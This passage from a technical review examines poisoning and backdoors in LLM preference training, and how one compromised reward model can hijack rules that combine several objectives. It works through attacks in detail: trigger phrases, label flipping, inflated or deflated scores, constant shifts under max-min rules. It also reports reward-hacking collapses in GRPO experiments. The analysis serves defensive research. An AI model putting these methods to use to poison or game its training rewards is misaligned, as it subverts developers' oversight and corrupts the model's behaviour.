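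In *PoisonBench*, the broadest comparison of models, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. In one test, they altered 3% of the comparisons so that a trigger would make the policy mention a brand or a political topic. The rise in mentions, averaged over four such targets, ranged across models from less than one percentage point to 82.

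Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the largest. In the Yi-1.5 family, it shrank from 2.3 points for the 6-billion-parameter version to 0.7 for the 9-billion-parameter version.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r and found a log-linear relationship with the frequency f of the planted mention. For the Llama-3-8b model and the target "Tesla", their fitted line is

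log f = 143.37r − 7.41.

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data thus multiplies the frequency by about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially alter a model's behaviour, but this line suggests the opposite for very small amounts:

| Comparisons poisoned | Predicted frequency of "Tesla" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
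| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

The line must flatten soon after 5%, since a frequency can't exceed 100%. Most of the change happens between 3% and 5%, which is also where Rando and Tramèr's policies became harmful. The training algorithms and target behaviours differed, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

An adversary who knows the whole data set may be able to produce the same reward model with fewer flips. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, derive bounds on the smallest number needed. In their simplest case, the reward model describes each response by a fixed list of n features, and training only sets the weights r on those features. For comparison i, let d_i be the difference between the two responses' features, and θ_i the probability that a labeller prefers the first. At the end of training,

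Σ θ_i d_i = Σ σ(r·d_i) d_i,

where σ(r·d_i) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins. The labels appear only on the left-hand side, which is a list of n numbers. When there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels give the same n numbers and therefore the same reward model. Some of those sets require fewer flips than others. Adding features to the reward model leaves the adversary fewer alternatives, so the minimum cost stays the same or rises.

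The reductions in flipped labels were modest in practice. Kusaka and colleagues took the attack that lengthens answers by flipping 5% of labels and looked for versions that flip fewer. On a data set of 74,000 comparisons, these versions flipped 8% to 13% fewer labels and worked about as well or better. On a data set of 161,000 comparisons, they flipped 20% to 30% fewer, but all three models tested lengthened their answers less than under the original attack. Even a 30% reduction only lowers the share of flipped labels from 5% to 3.5%.

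### Triggers that generalise

If a backdoor responds only to one exact phrase, ordinary users will rarely set it off. Fu and colleagues used the trigger "What do you think?" to lower Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score by 48%. Six paraphrases of the question lowered it by only 2% to 19%. Backdoors tied to a pattern generalised better. When the poisoned prompts stated that the year was 2024 or 2025 and the clean ones gave 2022 or 2023, the model was also unhelpful for 2026 and 2027, which were not in its training data.

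In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed phrase with a type of user, someone angry who makes a violent request. They poisoned the data with varied angry remarks and tested the model on ones it had not seen. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72% of these requests with 1% of the data poisoned, and to 86% with 10% poisoned.

These rates overstate the effect of the poisoning. A model poisoned with an unrelated trigger word, also at 1%, gave harmful answers to 48% of the same requests. Weak safety training therefore probably explains much of the 72%, and the varied triggers account for closer to 24 percentage points.

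Most of these tests used DPO, but Dutta and colleagues repeated some with PPO. For Gemma-2B with 1% of the data poisoned, the rate was 62% with DPO and only slightly lower, 57%, with PPO. Rando and Tramèr found that PPO requires about 5%, but the two results rest on different measures. Dutta and colleagues counted harmful answers to violent requests only, whereas Rando and Tramèr compared harmfulness scores across all kinds of harmful prompts. Rando and Tramèr's attack also needed less data when they limited it to one topic, so the 5% figure is best read as a result for one broad target and not as a general property of PPO.

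### One poisoned objective without any honest ones

None of these preference-poisoning experiments tests a poisoned reward model alongside unpoisoned ones. They use a single reward model or, in the case of DPO, none. They show that an adversary can compromise an objective, but not that the compromised objective can override others.

Two experiments come close to testing one compromised objective among several. Rando and Tramèr trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 3% poisoned, and found that combining the data made no difference to how far the backdoor generalised. Fu and colleagues used data with separate scores for four qualities, and poisoned 5% of it to damage one quality at a time. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21% to 58%, depending on the model, but honesty fell by at most 12%. Both experiments merged the qualities into a single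 set of comparisons before training, so neither tested an aggregation rule that combines a compromised score with uncompromised ones.

Averaging in honest objectives can greatly weaken an attack. In the four-response example, suppose a trigger makes the honesty model output one minus its honest score, so that T gets 0.8 and A gets 0.3. If the honesty model alone steers the policy at β = 0.1, T has a probability of 97.5%. Averaging its scores with those of the other two models reduces this to 4.3% and keeps A the most likely response at 61%, but this protection depends on clipping.

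### Defences at the level of the data

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the false labels in the answer-length experiment by discarding the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fitted worst. The share of answers longer than the clean policy's fell only from 73% to 65%, while the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%. A filter like this probably also removes honest labels on difficult cases, which a reward model needs.

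Wu and colleagues tried two filters on their language-model data and a method that adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it. None made much difference, even though only 0.3% of the labels were false. The noise method did better on product reviews. With 10% of those labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting a target and about 40% for demoting one.

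Dutta and colleagues tested six defences on a small model with 10% of its data poisoned. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 76% of requests with unseen triggers. Five of the six defences left the rate above 70%. The most effective, which merges the poisoned model with others, reduced it to 53%. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to identify the poisoned examples. It did better the more they told it about the triggers, but a real defender would rarely have that information.

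Changing the training algorithm helped a little. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7b, the average damage to helpfulness and harmlessness was 30.0% with DPO, 28.6% with a variant designed for noisy labels, and 22.7% with IPO, a variant less prone to overfitting.

Keeping the data sources separate looks more promising. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the responses of a poisoned policy. It rarely chose a response with a planted mention until most of the responses contained one. They did not train a policy on these choices, so the test only simulates the defence. With several objectives, the same reasoning favours training each reward model on data from a different source, so that one contaminated data set can't compromise them all.

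Adding clean data lowers the poisoned share. If the "Tesla" line holds here too, halving the share from 3% to 1.5% would make the planted mention nearly nine times rarer. But unless the new comparisons contain the trigger, the adversary still supplies all the labels on triggered prompts, so the clean data may weaken a backdoor without removing it.

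## Why a small weight does not cap an objective's pull in a weighted sum

Giving an untrusted objective a small weight in the sum Σ w_i r_i(y) limits how much it can contribute if poisoned only when something else limits its score, because the weight just multiplies that score.

### Scores without a limit

Suppose the honesty model in the four-response example keeps its true scores for A, B and C and changes only its score for T. With equal weights, A's three scores add up to 2.4. T's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness add up to 0.4, so T beats A once its honesty score passes 2.0.

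A lower weight on honesty raises this figure but does not remove it. If honesty has weight w and the other two objectives share the rest equally, T needs an honesty score above

0.7 + 0.65(1 − w)/w,

where 0.7 is A's honesty score and 0.65 is A's lead over T on the average of the other two objectives.

| Weight of honesty | Honesty score T needs |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 65 |
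| 0.001 | 650 |

An ordinary reward model outputs a number with no fixed range, so an adversary who controls it can make it output 650 as easily as 2. A single compromised objective can therefore dominate a weighted sum at any positive weight, just as it can dominate a plain mean.

### The spread of the scores counts as much as the weight

Scale matters even when nobody lies. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, describe a system that scores several candidate continuations at each step while a frozen language model writes. They prove that an objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores:

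1. Take one batch of responses. Let a_i be the standard deviation of objective i's scores in the batch and b_i their mean. Write each score as r_i(y) = a_i z_i(y) + b_i, so that the z_i have mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. The weighted sum becomes Σ (w_i a_i) z_i(y) + Σ w_i b_i.
3. The second sum is the same for every response, so it cannot affect the ranking. In the first, objective i has the coefficient w_i a_i.

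In the example, the standard deviations are 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.25 for honesty and 0.34 for harmlessness. With equal weights, their shares of the total coefficient are 28.6%, 30.5% and 40.9%. If the honesty model multiplied all its scores by ten, honesty's share would rise to 81%, although the model would still rank the responses in the same order.

Real reward models can differ by more than this. In Karmakar and colleagues' system, the median standard deviation within a batch was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and only 0.0008 for honesty. By the theorem, equal weights would give these objectives about 52%, 39% and 9% of the influence. When the researchers switched off normalisation, honesty as rated by another model fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and quality from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety did not change significantly. This is the order the theorem predicts. But the test also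 removed normalisation from another part of the selection rule, so differences in scale may not explain the whole drop.

The same thing happens in training with GRPO, which adds the rewards for each response before rescaling the totals. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculate the correlation between one reward and the resulting training signal. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this correlation equals σ_i/σ, the reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 thus have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the signal.

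Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time. In one case the model rewrote the English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and the result scored 0.99 on the readability formula. When the researchers normalised each reward before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time.

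*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the competing responses held fixed, GRPO's training signal for a response depends only on the sum of its rewards. A response with one hugely inflated score therefore gets the same signal as a response with the same total that scores well on every objective.

Dividing by a different number does not solve this. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards. The variance of the total reward, which is the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances, is 15.55. One reward's variance accounts for 14.17 of this, or 91.1%. By the formula in *MO-GRPO*, that reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the training signal, compared with 0.31 for each of the others.

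Hu and colleagues replace the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which do not depend on scale. The total stays the same, so for each prompt the reward-driven part of the update keeps its direction and only its length changes, to about 1.7 times the original in their example. They report better results in coding, tool use and agent security, but they did not design the method to resist a compromised reward. Under plain GRPO, a compromised objective with very large scores can take over the direction of the update but cannot lengthen it, because the divisor grows with the scores. The new divisor does not grow with them, so the objective could also lengthen the update.

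### Clipping

Clipping limits the score, and so gives the weight something definite to multiply. By the formula for the best policy, the log-odds of two responses are

log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + Σ w_i (r_i(y₁) − r_i(y₂))/β.

If clipping confines every score to a range of length R, the difference r_i(y₁) − r_i(y₂) lies between −R and R. An objective with weight w can therefore move the log-odds by at most wR/β compared with leaving it out. False scores can move the log-odds by at most 2wR/β compared with honest ones, because they can replace a difference of −R with a difference of R.

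In the example with equal weights and β = 0.1, these limits are 3.3 and 6.7. In the clipped attack described earlier, the honesty model gives T a score of 1 and the rest 0. This raises the log-odds of T against A from −6 to −1, so A is still more likely than T. The shift is 5 instead of 6.7 because the honesty model's uncompromised scores favoured A over T by only 0.5.

The attack multiplies T's odds against all the other responses together by exp(wR/β), which is 28 here. Without the honesty model, T would have a probability of 0.8%, or odds of about 1 to 124. Multiplying these odds by 28 gives the same 18% as before. The factor varies enormously with β:

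| Weight | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.4 | 28 | 300 trillion |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

So a small weight does limit an objective's pull if developers clip the scores and β is not too small. With a weight of 0.1 on honesty and β = 0.1, the same false report raises T only from 0.12% to 0.55%.

The numbers in the right-hand column look worse than they are, because a small β also magnifies the effect of the honest objectives, which count against T. When β is close to zero, the policy returns the response with the highest weighted sum, and the adversary succeeds only if wR exceeds the lead that the other objectives give the best rival. T wins once honesty's weight passes 0.394, B once it passes 0.167, and C once it passes 0.130. A weight of 15% would therefore keep out a response that is bad on every objective, but it would not stop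 the honesty model from replacing A with C. The closer two responses score on the honest objectives, the smaller the weight that can decide between them.

Clipping has to limit both high and low scores. A log-sigmoid transformation, for instance, limits how much a high score can add but not how much a low score can subtract, so a compromised objective could still favor T by giving every alternative a very low score.

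A response can keep its lead and still lose most of the training pressure in its favour. Lu and Jiang (2026) prove in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small training step changes an objective's average score by roughly the step size times the covariance between its scores and the combined scores. In the example, under the uniform starting policy, the covariance between helpfulness and the combined score is 0.038 when all three models are honest. The clipped attack cuts this to 0.002, so the first training step improves helpfulness about an eighteenth as much.

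Lu and Jiang also found evidence that giving objectives a common range does not make them count equally. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with three rewards between 0 and 1, for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. It solved 36% of the test problems, compared with 54% when trained on accuracy alone. The effect depends a lot on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods they tried improved all three qualities, but the plain weighted sum did not.

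Their remedy raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. In the highest setting they tested, this increased final accuracy from 36% to 44%. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) similarly shift weight towards objectives that lag behind, fluctuate or stagnate (*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*).

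Both methods assume that a neglected objective deserves more attention, which is dangerous if that objective is compromised. In the example, the false honesty scores have a covariance of −0.004 with the combined score, while the helpfulness and harmlessness scores have positive covariances. A rule that raises weights when covariance is low would therefore give the compromised model more weight, and Lu and Jiang's version never lowers a weight once it is raised. An adversary could probably exploit Yuan and colleagues' rule too, by reporting low scores that never improve.

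### Normalisation

Normalisation removes the advantage of a large scale, because multiplying all scores by ten or adding 100 to them doesn't change the normalised scores. Normalisation also limits how far one response's score can be from the rest. Let z₁, …, z_N be the normalised scores of N responses.

1. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is one, so the z's add up to 0 and their squares add up to N.
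2. Suppose one response has the score z. The other N − 1 scores then add up to −z.
3. For a given sum, the squares are smallest when all the scores are equal. The squares of the other scores therefore add up to at least z²/(N − 1).
4. So z² + z²/(N − 1) ≤ N, which simplifies to z² ≤ N − 1.

No response in a group of N can score above √(N − 1), and a response reaches this limit only if all the others are tied. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit from the formula for GRPO's training signal. If the code computes the standard deviation by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, the limit is slightly lower, at (N − 1)/√N.

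With four responses the limit is √3, about 1.73. If the honesty model puts T as far ahead as it can, the normalised scores are:

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | −0.58 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| B | 1.15 | −0.58 | −0.51 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.52 | −0.58 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| T | −1.36 | 1.73 | −1.39 | −1.02 |

A wins comfortably and T comes last, which is better than the result with clipping, where T tied with C. But if the honesty model promotes response B instead, B wins with a sum of 2.37, and if it promotes C, C wins with 2.16.

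The limit also becomes looser as the batch grows, because a rare response can stand out further in a larger batch and the honest objectives' opposition to T does not grow as fast. In a batch with one copy of T and equal numbers of A, B and C, A beats T with 31 responses, but T wins with 34. An adversary whose target is rare therefore benefits when developers sample more responses per prompt.

Normalisation also gives a small distortion of the scores the same effect as a large one. An honesty model that scores T at 0.501 and everything else at 0.500 gets the same normalised scores as one that scores T at 1,000 and everything else at 0. A developer checking the raw scores would see nothing unusual in the first model's. For the same reason, an uncompromised objective that scores the responses almost equally gains as much influence as one that scores them very differently.

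Rewards with equal influence on one batch can still have unequal influence on the trained model. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of answers over the limit hardly changed, both with GRPO and with their own method, *GDPO*, which normalises each reward before adding them. The share clearly rose only when the length weight was 0.25.

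The proposed explanation is that length is much easier to learn than correctness. When a smaller model was trained, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell at first. Lowering the length reward's weight has little effect until the weight is small enough to offset this difference in difficulty, and nobody knows in advance how small that is. The same reasoning suggests that a compromised objective would be most dangerous when its target behaviour is easy for the model to produce.

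### Picking the top score or sampling

Besides the limits on the scores, the way a system chooses a response from the combined scores also matters. Karmakar and colleagues prove that if the system always returns the response with the highest score, an error slightly greater than half the gap between the top two scores can change which response it returns. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is then 1, the largest possible.

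In the example, A leads C by only 0.033. The honesty model can put C ahead by lowering A's score and raising C's by slightly more than 0.05 each. If the system instead samples from the best policy at β = 0.1, this change moves the policy a distance of only 0.075.

Their proof contains a simple bound for sampling that is informative about small errors but not about a determined adversary. When each probability is proportional to the exponential of a score, and no score changes by more than d, the policy moves by at most d. For the small change to A and C, d is 0.167, a little over twice the actual distance. For the full clipped attack, the actual distance is 0.22, but d is 3, which is useless as a bound.

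*Swiss-Knife* adds another layer of protection by comparing candidates in pairs. Each comparison contributes between −½ and ½ to a candidate's rating, depending on the difference in scores divided by an estimate of their uncertainty. The theorem then bounds the movement of the policy by

2(N − 1)Lδ / (τs),

where δ is the largest error in any score, L is the steepest slope of the comparison function, τ is the sampling temperature and s is the smallest uncertainty that can apply to a pair. With Karmakar and colleagues' settings of seven candidates and a temperature of 8, this is about 0.6δ/s. The bound again exceeds 1, and so becomes useless, when the error is more than about 1.7 times the uncertainty.

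In this case the bound greatly understates the protection. With seven candidates, every rating lies between −3 and 3. At a temperature of 8, each candidate's probability must then be between 9.5% and 20.5%, whatever scores anyone reports. A random choice would give each candidate 14.3%. The 20.5% ceiling also applies to an outstandingly good candidate. Much of the robustness comes from the rule responding only weakly to all scores, honest or false. The working system standardises the ratings and adds the original scores back in before it samples, which raises the ceiling to about 32%, ignoring the uncertainty penalty.

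Because best-of-n can return only what the reference policy has produced, it has a limit of a different sort, which holds even with unbounded scores and an adversary who controls every objective. If T has probability p under the reference policy, then

P(best-of-n returns T) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

An adversary who can always put T first reaches the middle expression exactly. In the example, p is 25% and n is 4, so the probability of T rises from 0.4% to 68%. If scores are clipped to between 0 and 1 and the weights are equal, a compromised honesty model could bring that probability to between 6% and 25%, depending on how the system breaks ties between T and C.

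The limit is much more useful for rare responses. If the reference policy produces T once in 1,000 responses, T can appear at most 0.4% of the time with n = 4 and 6% with n = 64. Training on the winners would quickly weaken this protection. If the model fully learned to reproduce the winners, then with the 32 draws per round that Baumgärtner and colleagues used, the limit for T would rise from 3% after the first round to 64% after the second and nearly 100% after the third.

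### One flawed reward in a working sum

None of the multi-reward experiments described here involves an adversary. In the closest one, Li and colleagues deliberately combined a sound reward with a flawed one to train language models on math problems with GRPO. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for any negative answer, although only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. They measured how often the model solved a problem in at least one of four attempts and how often its answer was negative.

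| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B: solved | Qwen3-1.7B: negative | Qwen3-4B: solved | Qwen3-4B: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48% | 4% | 63% | 4% |
| Equal weights | 3% | over 99% | 4% | 100% |
| Flawed reward at 0.1 | 4% | over 99% | 62% | 4% |
| Each reward normalised | 3% | over 99% | 2% | 100% |

With equal weights, the flawed reward dominated both models. Reducing its weight to 0.1 prevented this in the larger model but not in the smaller one. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and it eventually gave almost nothing but negative answers at every weight, though smaller weights delayed this.

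GRPO rescales the total rewards within each group of responses, so a small weight need not limit an objective's pull. The clipping bound, under which a weight of 0.1 should limit the damage because both rewards lie between 0 and 1, assumes that the scores keep their scale. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a hard problem and none is correct. One is negative and receives 0.1, and the others receive 0. After rescaling, the negative answer has a score of √7, about 2.65, and it would have the same score if the weight were 0.9 or 0.001. The weight matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. A model that solves more problems has more such groups, which may be why the larger model resisted.

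Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with two yes-or-no rewards, that GRPO's average update leads to the behaviour that earns the easier reward whenever the rule treats both rewards alike. The result holds for any starting policy that gives every behaviour some probability, but it leaves out the KL penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, attributes the problem to the sum itself, because each component adds its points whether or not the answer is correct, and it is easier to look like a good agent than to answer correctly.

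The collapse also occurred in programming, where Li and colleagues added a second reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. With equal weights, the smaller model learned to write programs that exited immediately and solved none of the test problems. When trained on correctness alone, it solved 33%. A 30-billion-parameter model also collapsed when the researchers added the reward for negative answers.

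These flaws were crude, and a developer would soon notice a model that gives only negative answers. A takeover through a trigger would be harder to notice, but fewer training examples would contribute to it. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

Changing the structure of the sum worked better than changing its weights. Li and colleagues gave points for the second reward only when the answer was also correct. The models then solved 49% and 63% of the problems, about the same as with a reward for correctness alone. Liu and colleagues also made their length reward conditional on a correct answer. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53% to 58% under their method, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12%.

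This protection requires the developer to know which objective to trust. Li and colleagues choose it by training a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picking the reward that changes the model least. This method picked correctness in every test. A reward model that behaves normally except on triggered prompts might change the model just as little and be chosen. Whether any other objective counted at all would then depend on that reward model.

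## Rules that favour the worst-served objective

Choosing fixed weights means guessing how much each objective should count, and a bad guess can leave one objective neglected. Some rules avoid this by giving the most influence to whichever objective currently scores lowest. Researchers often call such rules robust, but the word has two meanings. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a policy that does well even if an opponent picks the least favourable weights, without being able to change the scores. Robust can also mean able to withstand an adversary who controls an objective and picks its scores, but cannot change the rule. A rule that is robust in the first sense can be very weak against this second kind of opponent.

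### Taking the lowest score

The simplest such rule gives each response the lowest of its scores, r(y) = min r_i(y). In the four-response example the minima are 0.7 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.1 for T. A leads by 0.2, compared with 0.03 under the equal-weight mean. A compromised honesty model can't help T by overrating it, because T's harmlessness score keeps its minimum at 0.1 however high its honesty score is.

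Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this rule under the name *worst-case optimisation*. Overoptimisation means that a policy keeps gaining reward from a flawed reward model while its true quality falls. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, both to label the comparisons for training five much smaller reward models and to score the true quality of the final responses. The five models shared training data and differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

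They also tried *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

r(y) = mean of the scores − c · variance of the scores.

Neither rule led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but the plain mean of the five models did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70% to 75% with noisy ones. In PPO training, both rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

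This is good evidence for using the minimum, but only against one kind of fault. All five models estimated the same quantity, and their random errors fell partly on different responses, so a low score from one was often a sign that the others' scores were too high. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are different quantities, so if the honesty model gives a response a low score, the other two scores are no reason to think the low score is wrong.

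### Winning by marking the others down

The honesty model can exploit this. Suppose it gives T a score of 1 and the rest 0, as in the clipped attack on the mean.

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty (false) | Harmlessness | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1 |

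A still has the highest mean, but T has the highest minimum. If the policy samples with β = 0.1, T's probability is 48% under the minimum and 18% under the mean. Best-of-n selection by the minimum returns T whenever it is among the draws.

The same trick works for B and C, and for any response that the honest objectives score above the bottom of the range. So one compromised objective can determine which response wins, however many objectives there are. In terms of breakdown points, an adversary must control all n scores to push their minimum arbitrarily high, but only one to push it arbitrarily low. Lowering scores is enough because the policy responds only to differences between responses, so lowering the scores of the others favours the response the adversary wants.

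Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that a reward that is too low does less damage in long training than one that is too high. That may well hold for ordinary errors, but it fails when an adversary chooses which responses to underrate. They consider a pure worst case too conservative, so they maximise a weighted mixture of a nominal reward (their best single estimate) and the worst case over a set of reward models. If we mix the mean and the minimum in the example, A still wins under the attack only if the mean has more than half of the weight. In a small demonstration, Yan and colleagues gave the nominal reward a weight of 0.4. If the mean had that weight in our example, T would win.

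The full system has another vulnerability. It has several scoring heads, each of which outputs a score and a standard deviation, and it takes the nominal reward from the head with the smallest standard deviation. An adversary who controlled one head could supply the nominal reward every time by reporting a tiny standard deviation.

Uncertainty-weighted optimisation does better here. With c = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n, A still beats T by 0.49 to 0.39. A larger c lets the adversary exploit the penalty for disagreement. At c = 2, the honesty model can score T at about 0.58, fairly close to T's other scores, and everything else at 0. The penalty then lowers the other options' totals so much that T narrowly beats A, by 0.249 to 0.242. If the scores aren't clipped, the adversary can even lower A's total by giving it an extremely high score, because this raises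 the variance much faster than the mean.

### Maximising the lowest average

The minimum can also apply to averages over the policy's responses instead of to single responses. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for the policy that maximises

min over i of (average of r_i(y) under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The algorithm is designed for groups of users with different preferences, each with its own reward model. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy using only that group's reward model.

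The case for favouring the worst-served objective is that a single reward model trained on pooled data serves minorities badly. When one group of simulated users outnumbered another by ten to one, the model predicted the majority's choices with 72% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, which is worse than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on it beat the untrained model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With max-min training, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. The test had only 50 prompts, so the differences are rough. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives in this way can also make training unstable.

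Son and colleagues apply the same idea at generation time, with objectives in place of groups. Their method, RMOD, extends blockwise controlled decoding. It predicts every objective's final reward for each candidate block, works out the worst-case weights and keeps the block with the highest weighted sum. The weights come from the following argument:

1. For any fixed weights w, the best policy achieves the value β log Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum over all responses that normalises its probabilities.
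2. The worst-case weights are therefore the ones that make Z(w) smallest. Log Z is convex in w, so a simple step-by-step search finds them.
3. The slope of β log Z(w) with respect to w_i is objective i's average reward under the policy. At the minimum, all objectives with a positive weight must have the same average, and an objective with zero weight must have an average at least as high.

In the example with β = 0.1 and each response treated as one block, the weights are 0.42 for helpfulness, 0.58 for honesty and 0 for harmlessness. The lowest average rises from 0.70 under equal weights to 0.73. But harmlessness loses all its influence because its average is 0.01 higher than the other two, and the probability of the somewhat harmful response B rises from 10% to 31%.

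A judge model compared responses to prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness data set with the reference policy's responses, on whichever quality came out worse. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. The gain was small, and RMOD took less than 4.5% more computing time.

### Taking all the weight with a constant

Max-min rules are sensitive to constants added to an objective's scores, which cancel out in a weighted sum. Suppose the honesty model subtracts 1 from every score. Honesty then has the lowest average whatever the policy does, so it permanently gets all the weight, and C's probability rises to 84%, as it would if the model subtracted only 0.32.

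An adversary can combine this with false rankings. If the honesty model scores T at −1 and everything else at −2, T's probability at β = 0.1 is 99.99%. With fixed equal weights, the same scores give T a probability of 18%.

Clipping scores to between 0 and 1 rules out those numbers but still allows a subtler attack. The honesty model scores T at 0.26 and everything else at 0. Even when the policy mostly produces T, honesty's average score is only 0.21, just below harmlessness's, so honesty keeps all the weight.

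| Rule (β = 0.1, clipped scores) | T, all honest | T, honesty model compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 0.1% | 18% |
| Minimum for each response | 0.2% | 48% |
| Max-min over policies | 0.2% | 82% |

Scoring T at 1 would have worked less well, because honesty would have appeared well served as soon as T became common. The best attack on max-min makes the compromised objective always appear badly served, which doesn't require extreme scores.

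A reward model that is flawed but not compromised can determine which response is chosen in the same way. Son and colleagues also tried best-of-n, selecting responses by the lower of their helpfulness and harmlessness scores. As n grew from 8 to 16, the win rate on the worse quality fell from 54.2% to 52.6%, while with equal weights it rose from 56.3% to 57%. They attribute the fall to overoptimisation of the harmlessness model. Harmlessness tended to be the lower reward, so errors in that model often decided the outcome. Taking the minimum made overoptimisation worse here, whereas Coste and colleagues found that it reduced overoptimisation when all the reward models measured the same quality.

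### Softer weights

Some newer methods shift weight towards neglected objectives without giving all the weight to one. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) trains one policy for many groups. Each group scores responses itself and sends only the scores to a server. The server keeps a running average h_i of each group's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and gives the group a weight α_i proportional to exp((1 − h_i)/0.1). It then combines the weighted scores as log(mean of exp(α_i r_i)), where r_i is the group's score. If the groups' scores are already almost equal, it uses the plain mean instead.

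APPA gives better results than a pure minimum. In a task where a 2-billion-parameter model had to rank survey answers as people in different countries would, the worst-served country scored 0.46 with APPA, 0.42 with the minimum and 0.36 with the mean. Srewa and colleagues stress that every group keeps a positive weight.

A positive weight can still be negligible. Each drop of 0.1 in a group's average multiplies its weight by about 2.7, so if two groups average 0.8 and a third reports scores averaging 0.5, the third gets 91% of the weight. Suppose that group got its low average by underrating every response to ordinary prompts by the same amount, and then on a triggered prompt it scores T at 1 and A at 0. If the other groups' scores come from the helpfulness and harmlessness columns, T's combined reward is 0.41 and A's is 0.03. The running average covers all prompts, so a few high scores on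 triggered ones barely reduce the group's weight.

The APPA experiments didn't test this. A frozen model predicted each group's preferences and supplied that group's scores, so no group could misreport. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Son and colleagues included a malicious participant in their experiments.

### A transformation that leaves a veto

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) favour weak scores by transforming each reward nonlinearly before adding them. They call a response y good on objective i if people would prefer it to a reference response, such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r_i(y) − r_i(reference)), where r_i is the reward for objective i and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). They add the logarithms of these probabilities. If judgements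 on different objectives are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

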